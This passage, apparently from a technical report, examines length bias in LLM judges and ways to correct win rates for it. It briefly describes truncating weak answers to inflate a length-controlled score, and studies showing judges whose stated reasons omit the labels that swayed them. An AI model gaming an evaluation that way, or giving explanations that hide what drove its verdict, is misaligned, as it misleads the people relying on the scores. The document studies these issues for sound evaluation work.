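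People and judges also made different numbers of comparisons, so they didn't all rate the same set of pairs. *MTalk-Bench* is therefore decent evidence that both people and judges tend to choose longer spoken answers, but weak evidence that judges do so more than people.

### Padding without content

Ordinary answers can't show how a judge reacts to words that add nothing. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this directly as part of a study of typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer, such as A or B, and write no text. Most are language models adapted for the purpose. The researchers ran eight of them and seven ordinary LLM judges on tests from CALM, the benchmark that Ye and colleagues introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?*.

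CALM tests length bias with pairs of correct answers and pads only the weaker, less clear one. A judge biased against padding passes easily, because that bias pushes it towards the better answer. Lukassen and colleagues therefore added a version that pads the better answer, where the same bias can change the verdict. They subtracted the verdict changes that occur when the judge is given the same prompt twice, and called a judge biased only if the 95% interval for the remainder lay entirely above five changes per 100 verdicts.

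All five recent LLM judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol) showed a bias against padding. They marked the better answer down when it was padded, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo marked it up. All of the judges had been told to ignore length.

If the baseline's extra 100 tokens are restatements and polite closing offers of help, a current judge may penalise the baseline for them and make the team's short-answer student look better than it is. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that a judge will underrate the student because its answers are shorter.

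Still, marking down padding may not be a mistake. In one example, the clear answer explains in three sentences that a pen costs $1. The padded version adds phrases such as "interestingly enough" and states the result twice. The original was better mainly because it was clear, and padding makes it less clear. A careful human reader might also switch to the other answer in some cases, but Lukassen and colleagues collected no human verdicts on the padded texts. The questions also have definite answers, and a judge may treat padding differently in an essay or in advice.

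When the better answer was padded, only three of the eight typed decision models showed a bias, while all five recent LLM judges did. The median LLM judge from 2026 also costs 37 times as much per comparison as a typed decision model. But all eight typed models had a position bias, which the recent LLM judges hardly showed, so a team that switched to a typed model would need to run every pair in both orders.

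Lukassen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on Jev, one of the typed decision models. Jev did not favour the longer of two answers, but its accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the worse answer was written more elaborately. A judge can therefore pass a test of length bias and still be misled by elaborate writing, which often makes answers longer.

Verdicts from the typed decision models are easier to change when the model gives them a low probability. Across most of the tests, irrelevant changes to the prompt reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Comparisons between a student and its baseline will often be close calls, with probabilities below 0.6.

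### Length as a carrier of information

Judges can favour longer ordinary answers and still mark down padding if the longer answers usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, developed this idea by splitting the quality that a judge perceives into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

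Here $z$ is an answer to the instruction $x$, and $e$ is the judge. Desirability, $D$, is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity, but not on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. The researchers measured $H$ as conditional entropy, which is higher for varied text than for repetitive text. A model wins a comparison when its answer has the higher $Q$.

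To test the split, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions under different prompts, then judge those answers against its own ordinary ones. The first set of prompts changed desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Biased, contradictory, illogical or toxic answers won far less than half the time, while answers prompted to be relevant or logical won more than half the time.

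Two of these prompts are directly relevant to length bias. One repeated the ordinary answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information, and these answers won less than half the time. The other asked for long answers full of broad, unrelated details, and they did much worse than the ordinary ones. So even this judge from 2023 did not reward length regardless of content.

The second set of prompts changed information mass without restricting desirability. GPT-4 had a win rate of 16.0% when told to be concise and 65.8% when told to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues got similar results with almost the same prompts. Hu and colleagues also told GPT-4 to keep its answers within certain word ranges and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words and an entropy of 0.569.

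| Words requested | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

The win rate rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and falls in the last row. Information mass grows much less than word count. The longest answers have more than six times as many words as the shortest but only about 25% more entropy, which makes sense if later paragraphs repeat much of what came before. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in speech, where very short answers did badly but extra time beyond some minimum helped little.

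The drop in the last row is a problem for the theory, because entropy is still rising there. Hu and colleagues explain it as a loss of desirability, since very long answers can become less consistent. That is plausible, but they didn't measure desirability separately from the verdicts, so they could explain any win by a longer answer as more information and any loss as lower desirability. This makes the theory hard to refute. It would be more convincing if people rated each answer's consistency on its own and those ratings predicted which long answers lose.

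Entropy is also a poor measure of what a reader needs. In the earlier router example, the warning that a reset erases the password takes one sentence and adds little entropy, but without it the reader could lose an afternoon. A paragraph on the history of routers would add more entropy but be useless. The split helps explain why judges respond to length, but a team can't use it to decide whether the information a student left out was worth keeping.

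Hu and colleagues also showed that a short prompt can change a win rate without any change to the model. Their prompt, which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers, raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%. Averaged over six sets of questions, the same prompt raised GPT-3.5's win rate from 13.9% to 37.4%. A student with a 44% win rate is six points below parity, a much smaller gap than changes in style can produce.

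### Preference data and reward models

Judges may favour longer answers because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Hu and colleagues suggest that people choose detailed answers, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of detail, and the language model learns the same preference and applies it when judging.

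Lukassen and colleagues examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They then gave GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers to ten reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. The average scores were 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones. These averages mean little because the reward models use different scales, but the fact that all ten produced the same order is more persuasive. Lukassen and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *A Long Way to Go* by Singhal and colleagues, with the observation that reward models favour longer responses.

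These results don't prove that the reward models are wrong, because the detailed answers may have been better. Also, not all the preference data comes from people. For example, two of the 14 datasets derive from UltraFeedback, where a model rated the answers. Some of the preference for length may therefore have passed from one model to another through the training data.

There is better evidence that training on preferences makes models write more. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The largest version's average answer grew from 184 to 267 words, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 8.3 points. Against reference answers of similar length, its win rate rose by 7.0 points. For the smallest version, the two gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points.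 Most of the improvement remained with the length-matched references, so the training did more than lengthen the text, though the comparison is approximate because the two sets of reference answers differ.

The last step in this explanation is the least certain. A model that learned to write long answers won't necessarily prefer them when it judges. Comparing the same judge before and after preference training would test this directly. The explanation also has to account for the judges from 2026, which penalise padding. Their developers may have trained them to avoid empty text, or the judges may just be better at recognising it. Lukassen and colleagues can't tell which, because the training data are not public.

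### Are judges only following people?

In all three studies with human raters, people preferred longer or more detailed answers, so a judge that does the same may be correctly reflecting human preferences. Haste is not a good explanation for the preference in Mikhailov and colleagues' data, where annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and had to justify their choices.

Hu and colleagues' results are the best support for the objection. They asked 25 people who work in technology, including researchers, to compare GPT-4's concise and detailed answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%, a difference of about 51 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 16.0% and 65.8%, a difference of about 50 points. The judge was therefore no more sensitive to this change than people were. It also gave the concise answers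 a higher win rate than people did, both for GPT-4 and for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Correcting this judge for length could move its verdicts further from what people prefer.

But the objection can't explain all of the *PRIMEAPE* results. GPT-4o-mini exceeded the annotators by 11.3 points and Qwen3-32B by only 2.2, on largely the same pairs, so the two judges can't both match the annotators equally well. The excess also grows with the difference in length, which it would have no reason to do if judges matched the annotators. In English, the average excess on overall quality was 6.7 points. With that excess, a student that people rated equal to the baseline would receive a win rate of about 43% if its answers were always shorter.

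The size of the excess also depends on who the annotators are. In Hindi, annotators chose the longer answer 77.0% of the time, and the judges chose it 2.8 percentage points less often. Mikhailov and colleagues had only 15 annotators for all seven languages, so the Hindi result may reflect the habits of a few people. The same verdicts from a judge could look biased when compared with one group of raters and unbiased when compared with another.

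Agreement with people is also the wrong standard for some purposes. If human raters reward padding, a judge that matches them perfectly has the same length bias, but its excess is zero. Another judge might give no credit for padding but more credit than people do for a fourth example or an extra caveat. Its excess would be positive, even though the extra text has content. Unlike a comparison with human raters, expansion pairs can distinguish these two judges.

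The evidence that judges favour longer answers is fairly weak when the extra text adds no content. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the GPT-4 judge preferred a single answer to three copies of it, and the five judges from 2026 gave padded answers lower scores. Soumik's scores are too uncertain to change this conclusion. The evidence that judges prefer longer ordinary answers is stronger, at least for judges from 2024 and 2025. It is unclear whether the 2026 judges share this preference, because Lukassen and colleagues tested them on padding but did not compare their choices between ordinary answers with human choices.

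If the team's judge is a recent model, this makes the first of the three explanations for the 44% win rate less likely. In that case, the student probably lost few verdicts for leaving out restatements and closing offers. More likely, the baseline's longer answers contained something the judge rewarded, or the student made more mistakes. The team can check this by reading some of the pairs the student lost and listing what only the baseline's answer contained. If users would not miss most of these items, the judge is overvaluing detail, which a test with empty padding would not have revealed.

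## Whether telling the judge to ignore length works

The easiest remedy for a judge that overvalues long answers is to tell it in its prompt to ignore length. Developers have done this since the first LLM judges, but few experiments have measured the effect.

### The repeated-list test

Zheng and colleagues' pairwise prompt for MT-Bench includes the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Since the prompt also rewards detail, a judge that follows it has to distinguish useful detail from extra words.

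Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges could ignore length. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items above the originals, so a list of five items became ten. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 failed on 8.7% (2 of 23). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

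With only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 1% to 28%. The failure rate also doesn't show whether GPT-4 ignored the padding or marked it down, because a tie and a vote for the original both count as a pass. More importantly, Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the test without the sentence about length. If the judges saw the standard prompt, the sentence clearly failed to prevent length bias in two of them, but GPT-4 might have done just as well without it.

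### Rubrics and step-by-step analysis

A team could instead ask the judge to evaluate more carefully in general. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared his plain prompt with three alternatives. The rubric prompt has the judge score each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then give a verdict. The step-by-step prompt has it analyse the answers before deciding. The combined method merges the two prompts and runs each pair in both orders, counting disagreements as ties. Soumik doesn't describe any of these prompts as telling the judge to ignore length.

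The first table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human one on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

| Judge | Plain | Rubric | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

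The rubric alone made little difference, and none of its effects was statistically significant. Step-by-step analysis clearly helped Claude. The combined method produced the largest gains, but some of them may have come from running both orders. For Gemini Flash, running both orders with the plain prompt raised agreement by 4.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the combined method.

The second table shows the signed length scores on Soumik's 50 expansion pairs. He gives no such scores for the rubric alone.

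| Judge | Plain | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

The average score rose from +0.18 with the plain prompt to +0.30 with step-by-step analysis and +0.33 with the combined method, and only Gemini Pro's score fell. Claude had the largest gain in agreement with people, but it went from slightly favouring shorter text to slightly favouring longer text. A team that looked only at agreement would miss this shift.

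A judge's agreement with people and its length bias can rise together because human raters also tend to prefer longer answers. Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. In the combined method, the rubric may add to this effect, since its criteria of completeness and depth of reasoning favour longer answers and no criterion rewards brevity. Length scores may also rise because a judge that declares fewer ties has more chances to show a preference. On MT-Bench, Claude declared 98 ties with the plain prompt and 14 with the step-by-step one. But GPT-4o's ties increased from 14 to 42 and its length score still rose by 0.30, so fewer ties can't be the whole explanation.

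The evidence that elaborate prompts increase length bias is fairly weak, because there were only 50 pairs and some of the increase may reflect better recognition of the 16 failed expansions. Still, the results give a team good reason not to assume that a rubric or step-by-step analysis will remove the bias. Soumik found no method that reduced it consistently across judges.

Gains in agreement may not carry over to other data either. The rubric slightly raised Llama's agreement on MT-Bench, but on 200 pairs from LLMBar it lowered Llama's agreement with the correct label from 66.5% to 58.5%. LLMBar is a benchmark whose adversarial pairs contain a good answer and a worse one that is superficially appealing.

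### The same pairs with and without a warning

Few experiments give recent judges the same pairs with and without a warning about length. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran one in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, using 500 pairs of answers to grade-school mathematics problems. In each pair, the judge had to pick the correct answer over a longer wrong one. In the standard prompt, the researchers already told judges to focus on correctness and avoid bias. In the version with the warning, they described length bias by name, explained that more steps don't make an answer more correct, and told the judge not to penalise short answers.

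Yin and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which the judge checked its first verdict for length bias and then decided again. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

| Judge | Standard prompt | With warning | With second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

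The warning had almost no effect. With it, Claude judged six more of the 500 pairs correctly, gpt-oss three fewer and Gemma five fewer. Even Claude's gain would be statistically significant only if the warning had turned no correct verdict into a wrong one. Yin and colleagues write in their abstract that warnings bring "consistent improvements", but that isn't true of their results for length.

Warning the same judges about invented academic citations did help. When the wrong answer contained such citations, the warning raised Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8% and Claude's from 78.8% to 90.6%. Length is harder to discount than a citation, because every answer has some length and the judge still has to read the extra steps to check them. Warnings about elaborate formatting didn't help either, and accuracy fell slightly for all three judges.

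The second pass looks more promising, especially for Gemma. Part of its benefit could come from extra reasoning, since the standard prompt told the judge to answer without explanation. But when Yin and colleagues had Claude look for "any systematic bias" without naming length, it was 94.8% accurate, compared with 98.6% when they named length. So naming the bias seems to help, at least for Claude, when the judge has a verdict to check. The second pass requires more model calls for every comparison, and Yin and colleagues haven't tested it on open-ended questions, where no single answer is correct.

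Yin and colleagues don't report the reverse test, in which the long answer is correct and the short one is wrong, so these results don't show whether a judge overcorrects.

Other studies offer some evidence of overcorrection. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, all five of the 2026 judges that marked down padding had been told to ignore length, but there was no run without the instruction, so we can't tell whether it caused this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a similar pattern in reward models. An older one favoured verbose correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them. The paper also warns that efforts to remove length bias can create the opposite bias, making a model prefer a concise wrong answer to a correct one. This evidence is about trained reward models, though, and a sentence in a prompt may have a weaker effect.

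### Unstated criteria

An instruction to ignore length may fail partly because the judge has preferences of its own. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit criteria, which come from the prompt, from implicit ones, which the judge applies independently of its instructions or against them. In its experiment, four judges compared models on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions, and gave separate preferences for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as an overall preference. The average correlation between models' scores on a criterion and their overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness and 0.881 for correctness, but only 0.114 for conciseness, even though conciseness was on the judges' list of criteria.

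These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts. Each judge gave all its preferences together, so liking one answer could have raised that answer's style score too. In a second, more direct experiment, Feuer and colleagues altered one model's answers and measured how much its score fell. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, cut the score by 63%. Making one important fact in each answer wrong cut it by only 13%.

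A judge can easily detect that an answer is terse, but it may lack the knowledge to detect a factual error. Extreme compression can also make an answer hard to follow, even if it keeps every claim. So part of the 63% may be a fair penalty, and errors may have had a small effect partly because the judge missed them. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might catch more of the errors.

An instruction to ignore length may be especially hard to follow because it goes against what most people prefer. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes as judges with explicit criteria and found them less accurate when the criterion favoured the answer that the crowd had liked less. The paper suggests that the models had learned the crowd's taste from training on human preferences, and that this led them to depart from the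 criteria. Since crowds tend to like long answers, judges would often have the same difficulty with a criterion that favours a short one.

A prompt can also leave the judge to decide which criterion matters more. The MT-Bench prompt, for example, gives no rule for choosing between a more detailed answer and a clearer one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight judges the exact scores of both answers on each criterion, so the judges didn't have to assess quality. The judges were correct on every control case, in which either one answer dominated or the scores were equal. But in 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted and the instructions didn't determine a winner, the judges still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the judge.

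The judges chose the same answer in both orders 577 times. Each time they chose the answer that was ahead on more criteria, even though Pan and colleagues had explicitly banned this majority rule. The experiment wasn't about length, and these six models don't reason before answering, but it is strong evidence that forbidding a judge to use a rule does not stop its verdicts from following that rule. Four reasoning judges did not fully avoid the problem either. Even with an explicit rule for conflicts between real answers, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 cases.

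### Why the judge's reasons don't settle it

A team can't confirm that the instruction worked just by finding no mention of length in the judge's explanations, because those explanations may leave out whatever influenced the verdict.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added labels to pairs of answers, for example presenting one as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points in the same test. Neither judge ever mentioned the labels as a reason in its explanations. Both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

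These cues were labels, so the experiment doesn't directly show that judges' explanations omit the effect of length. The prompt also included instructions to consider correctness and clarity, which may have encouraged explanations in those terms. The problem could be worse with length, because a judge can easily call a longer answer more detailed without mentioning its length.

In one example from Zheng and colleagues' repeated-list test, the question was about the central dogma of molecular biology, and the padded answer described the same two processes twice. GPT-3.5 praised the padded answer as more detailed and comprehensive. Claude-v1 called it fuller and more insightful, and credited it for naming the scientist who coined the term, although the other answer named him in the same words. A team that read only these two explanations would think the longer answer contained more information.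 GPT-4 pointed out the repetition and chose the shorter answer.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) also concluded that judges' explanations of their mistakes are not enough to reveal their biases. *BiasScope* uses these explanations only to find possible biases, then confirms each one by altering answers and checking whether the judge's error rate rises.

### Testing the instruction

A team can check whether the instruction works by running the paired test with and without it and comparing the verdicts pair by pair. The two prompts should differ only in that instruction, because if the team also adds a rubric, it won't know which change mattered. McNemar's test, described earlier, can then show whether the changed verdicts lean in one direction by more than chance would explain.

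Individual verdicts can also change when the same prompt is run again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on repeated runs had a flip rate of 0% on some questions and 46% on one coding question. The team should therefore run the original prompt twice to measure this noise before examining the pairs whose verdicts changed for clues about what the instruction did.

The test should include all the kinds of pairs described earlier, because a judge that has begun to penalize length can do well on a test that has only expansion pairs. In real data, whether the longer answer is usually better depends on the source. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs in one adversarial part of LLMBar, but in 55% of the benchmark's natural pairs. An instruction that makes a judge penalize length would probably help on the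 adversarial pairs and could hurt on the natural ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the instruction lowers the team's score on expansion pairs from +0.22 to +0.04 but also lowers the judge's accuracy on 100 truncation pairs from 96% to 84%. The judge now gets 14 pairs wrong that it had got right, and two right that it had got wrong. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the loss is unlikely to be noise. The instruction has made the judge less sensitive to missing content as well as to padding.

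With this prompt, the short-answer student's win rate might rise from 44% to 49%, but that would not be evidence that the student is nearly as good as the baseline. Some of the new wins might come from answers like the one about the router, where the judge no longer penalized the student for omitting the warning.

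## Correcting a win rate for length

If telling a judge to ignore length doesn't work, a team can keep the verdicts and adjust the win rate it calculates from them. The best-known adjustment is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced for AlpacaEval in 2024. It estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

### The regression

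The method has two steps. The first is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The second is to set the length part to zero and recalculate the win rate. Dubois and colleagues' regression adds up a model term, a length term and an instruction term, in that order:

$$q(y=1) = \operatorname{logistic}\big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh(d) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big), \qquad d = \frac{L_m - L_b}{s}$$

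Here $q(y=1)$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers $z_m$, model $m$'s answer to instruction $x$, over $z_b$, the baseline's answer. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, turns any number $u$ into a probability. It maps zero to 50% and positive numbers to higher probabilities.

In the model term, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ stand for the strength of the model and the baseline, apart from the effects of length and instruction.

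In the length term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them across all prompts. A $d$ of −1 means that the model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The tanh function compresses $d$ to between −1 and 1, so extra length matters less and less; tanh(1) is 0.76, but tanh(2) is only 0.96. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.

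In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison. If the baseline is unusually good at coding, most models will lose on coding prompts, and accounting for this makes the other estimates more precise. Dubois and colleagues estimated $\gamma_x$ from more than 120 models together, then fitted the remaining coefficients for each model separately so that adding a new model would not change the older scores. A team with one student and its own prompts has no such collection of models and can leave this term out.

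When the two answers have the same length, the length term is zero. The length-controlled win rate is therefore

$$\text{winrate}^{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all the prompts. It keeps the symmetry of the raw win rate.

### An invented example

Suppose the instruction term is left out, the model effect $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is +0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, and the student's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The predicted probability of a win is

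$$\operatorname{logistic}(0.2 + 0.8 \times \tanh(-1)) = \operatorname{logistic}(-0.41) \approx 40\%$$

With the length term at zero, it becomes

$$\operatorname{logistic}(0.2) \approx 55\%$$

The student would probably lose this comparison at its actual length and win it at equal length.

The correction can also lower a score. If the judge penalizes longer answers, as several judges from 2026 did with padded ones, the length coefficient may be negative. With a coefficient of −0.8, the same student would have a 69% chance of winning at its actual length, and its corrected win rate would again be 55%.

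To estimate the length coefficient, the regression needs prompts with different length gaps. Suppose the team's student writes as much as the baseline on half the prompts and wins 50% of those, but writes much less on the other half and wins only 38%. Its raw win rate is 44%. Its corrected win rate is about 50%, the rate on the half where lengths match, assuming the two halves differ in nothing else that affects the win rate. If the student almost always writes less, there are few or no prompts where lengths match, and the corrected win rate becomes an extrapolation.

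### Deliberate truncation

Without a safeguard, a developer could exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and keeping only those that are about as long as the baseline's and much better. The shortened answers would lose and the intact ones would win, so the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected one was 25.9%.

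The safeguard is regularisation, a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ when fitting the regression. With this penalty, the model term accounts for poor results first, and the length term explains what remains. Regularisation reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, with almost no effect on models whose outputs had not been manipulated. The safeguard is only partial, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw win rate.

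A student could produce the same pattern by accident. If it tends to stop early on hard questions, many of its wrong answers will also be short, and the correction will partly offset the penalty for those errors.

### The results from 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction with the concise and detailed prompts described earlier. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The table shows the results for all six models.

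| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

The correction worked very well for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points, and for GPT-3.5 it grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues report a clear improvement, from 25% to 10%, because they measure the spread relative to each model's average score, and the correction raised those averages. The absolute differences show how many points of a win rate still depend on verbosity, and they improved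 less than the relative figures.

Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a good correction should not hide useful content that the concise answers left out.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07). Models with short answers gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models with longer answers than the baseline's dropped eight places.

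### How researchers use it now

Researchers still use such corrections, often reporting the corrected score next to the raw one. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which compares ways of controlling answer length during reinforcement learning, reports standard and length-controlled scores from Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark with a built-in length correction. Both scores are based on the same answers and verdicts, so any difference between them comes from the correction. The paper's preferred method kept its lead over the competing length-control methods after the correction.

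*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Dubois and colleagues' formula to answers adapted to individual users. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses the same idea to separate length from other features of an answer. It estimates how much a feature changes the probability of winning when the difference in word count is held fixed.

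Correcting for length sometimes barely changes the win rate. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the corrected and raw win rates agree to within one or two points, as expected when the source text largely determines how long a translation should be. The paper puts the number of items needed for the correction at about 400 per comparison, so it reports only raw win rates for the separate translation directions, which have fewer.

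That paper mostly takes its standard errors from the raw verdicts, which leaves out the uncertainty in the length coefficient. Refitting the regression on many resamples of the prompts is safer, and *Automated Concept Discovery* does this with 1,000 resamples.

### Matching answers by length

A simpler alternative is to compare only answers of similar length. *reWordBench* (2025) uses this method to test whether a reward model trained to be more robust won only by favouring longer answers. The test kept only pairs of answers that differed by at most three tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs in each of three settings. On these pairs, the model's win rates were 58%, 57% and 52%.

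Matching requires no assumption about how the win rate varies with length, but it discards most of the data. The margin of error is about 6 points with 250 pairs and about 10 with 100, so the 52% result is not evidence of an advantage. The remaining prompts may also be unusual. For example, they may include many questions with one-line answers, which leave little room for two models to differ in length or quality.

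Dubois and colleagues considered a method that keeps all the pairs. It averages two win rates, one for the prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for those where it wrote less. This length-balanced win rate had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but truncating bad answers raised the win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points under the regression method. If a model writes more than the baseline on only a few prompts, those prompts determine half its score.

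In AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues instead match answers by changing the reference. They had GPT-4 write a set of references for each of the five word ranges listed earlier. The judge then compares each answer from the tested model with the reference in the same range, so no prompt has to be dropped.

AdapAlpaca relies on its references being equally good at every length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a given length could change its meaning or quality. The ranges are also wide, so a 210-word answer can be compared with a 390-word one. At roughly three words for every four tokens, the invented student averages about 225 words and its baseline about 300. Both averages fall in the 200–400 range, so matching by range would often leave the length gap between them unchanged.

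Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to criticise the length-controlled win rate. They took GPT-4's answers under three of the prompts described earlier and had people and a GPT-4 judge compare them first with AlpacaEval's ordinary references and then with length-matched ones.

| Prompt | People, ordinary references | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected | People, matched | Judge, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
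| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues report that, with ordinary references, the corrected win rates differ from the human ones by an average of 16 points. They conclude that adjusting for length after the judge has given its verdicts is unreliable, because length affects what people prefer.

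The corrected win rate estimates the result at equal length, so a fairer comparison is with the human figures from the length-matched references. Its average error is then about 6 points, and for the third prompt it is more than 9 points too low. This is still much worse than the judge with length-matched references, which is within about one point of the human figures. The correction only roughly estimates what matching measures directly, so matching is the better method if a team can get baseline answers at suitable lengths without making them worse.

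The human win rate also depends heavily on which answers the concise ones are compared with. People preferred the concise answers to ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, but preferred them to answers of similar length 29.6% of the time. Both figures are correct, but publishing only the second would hide how strongly people preferred the ordinary answers.

### Style control in Arena's rankings

Chatbot Arena faces a similar problem with human votes. Its rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the researchers added features of the answers to this regression:

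$$P(\text{A wins}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k Z_k\right)$$

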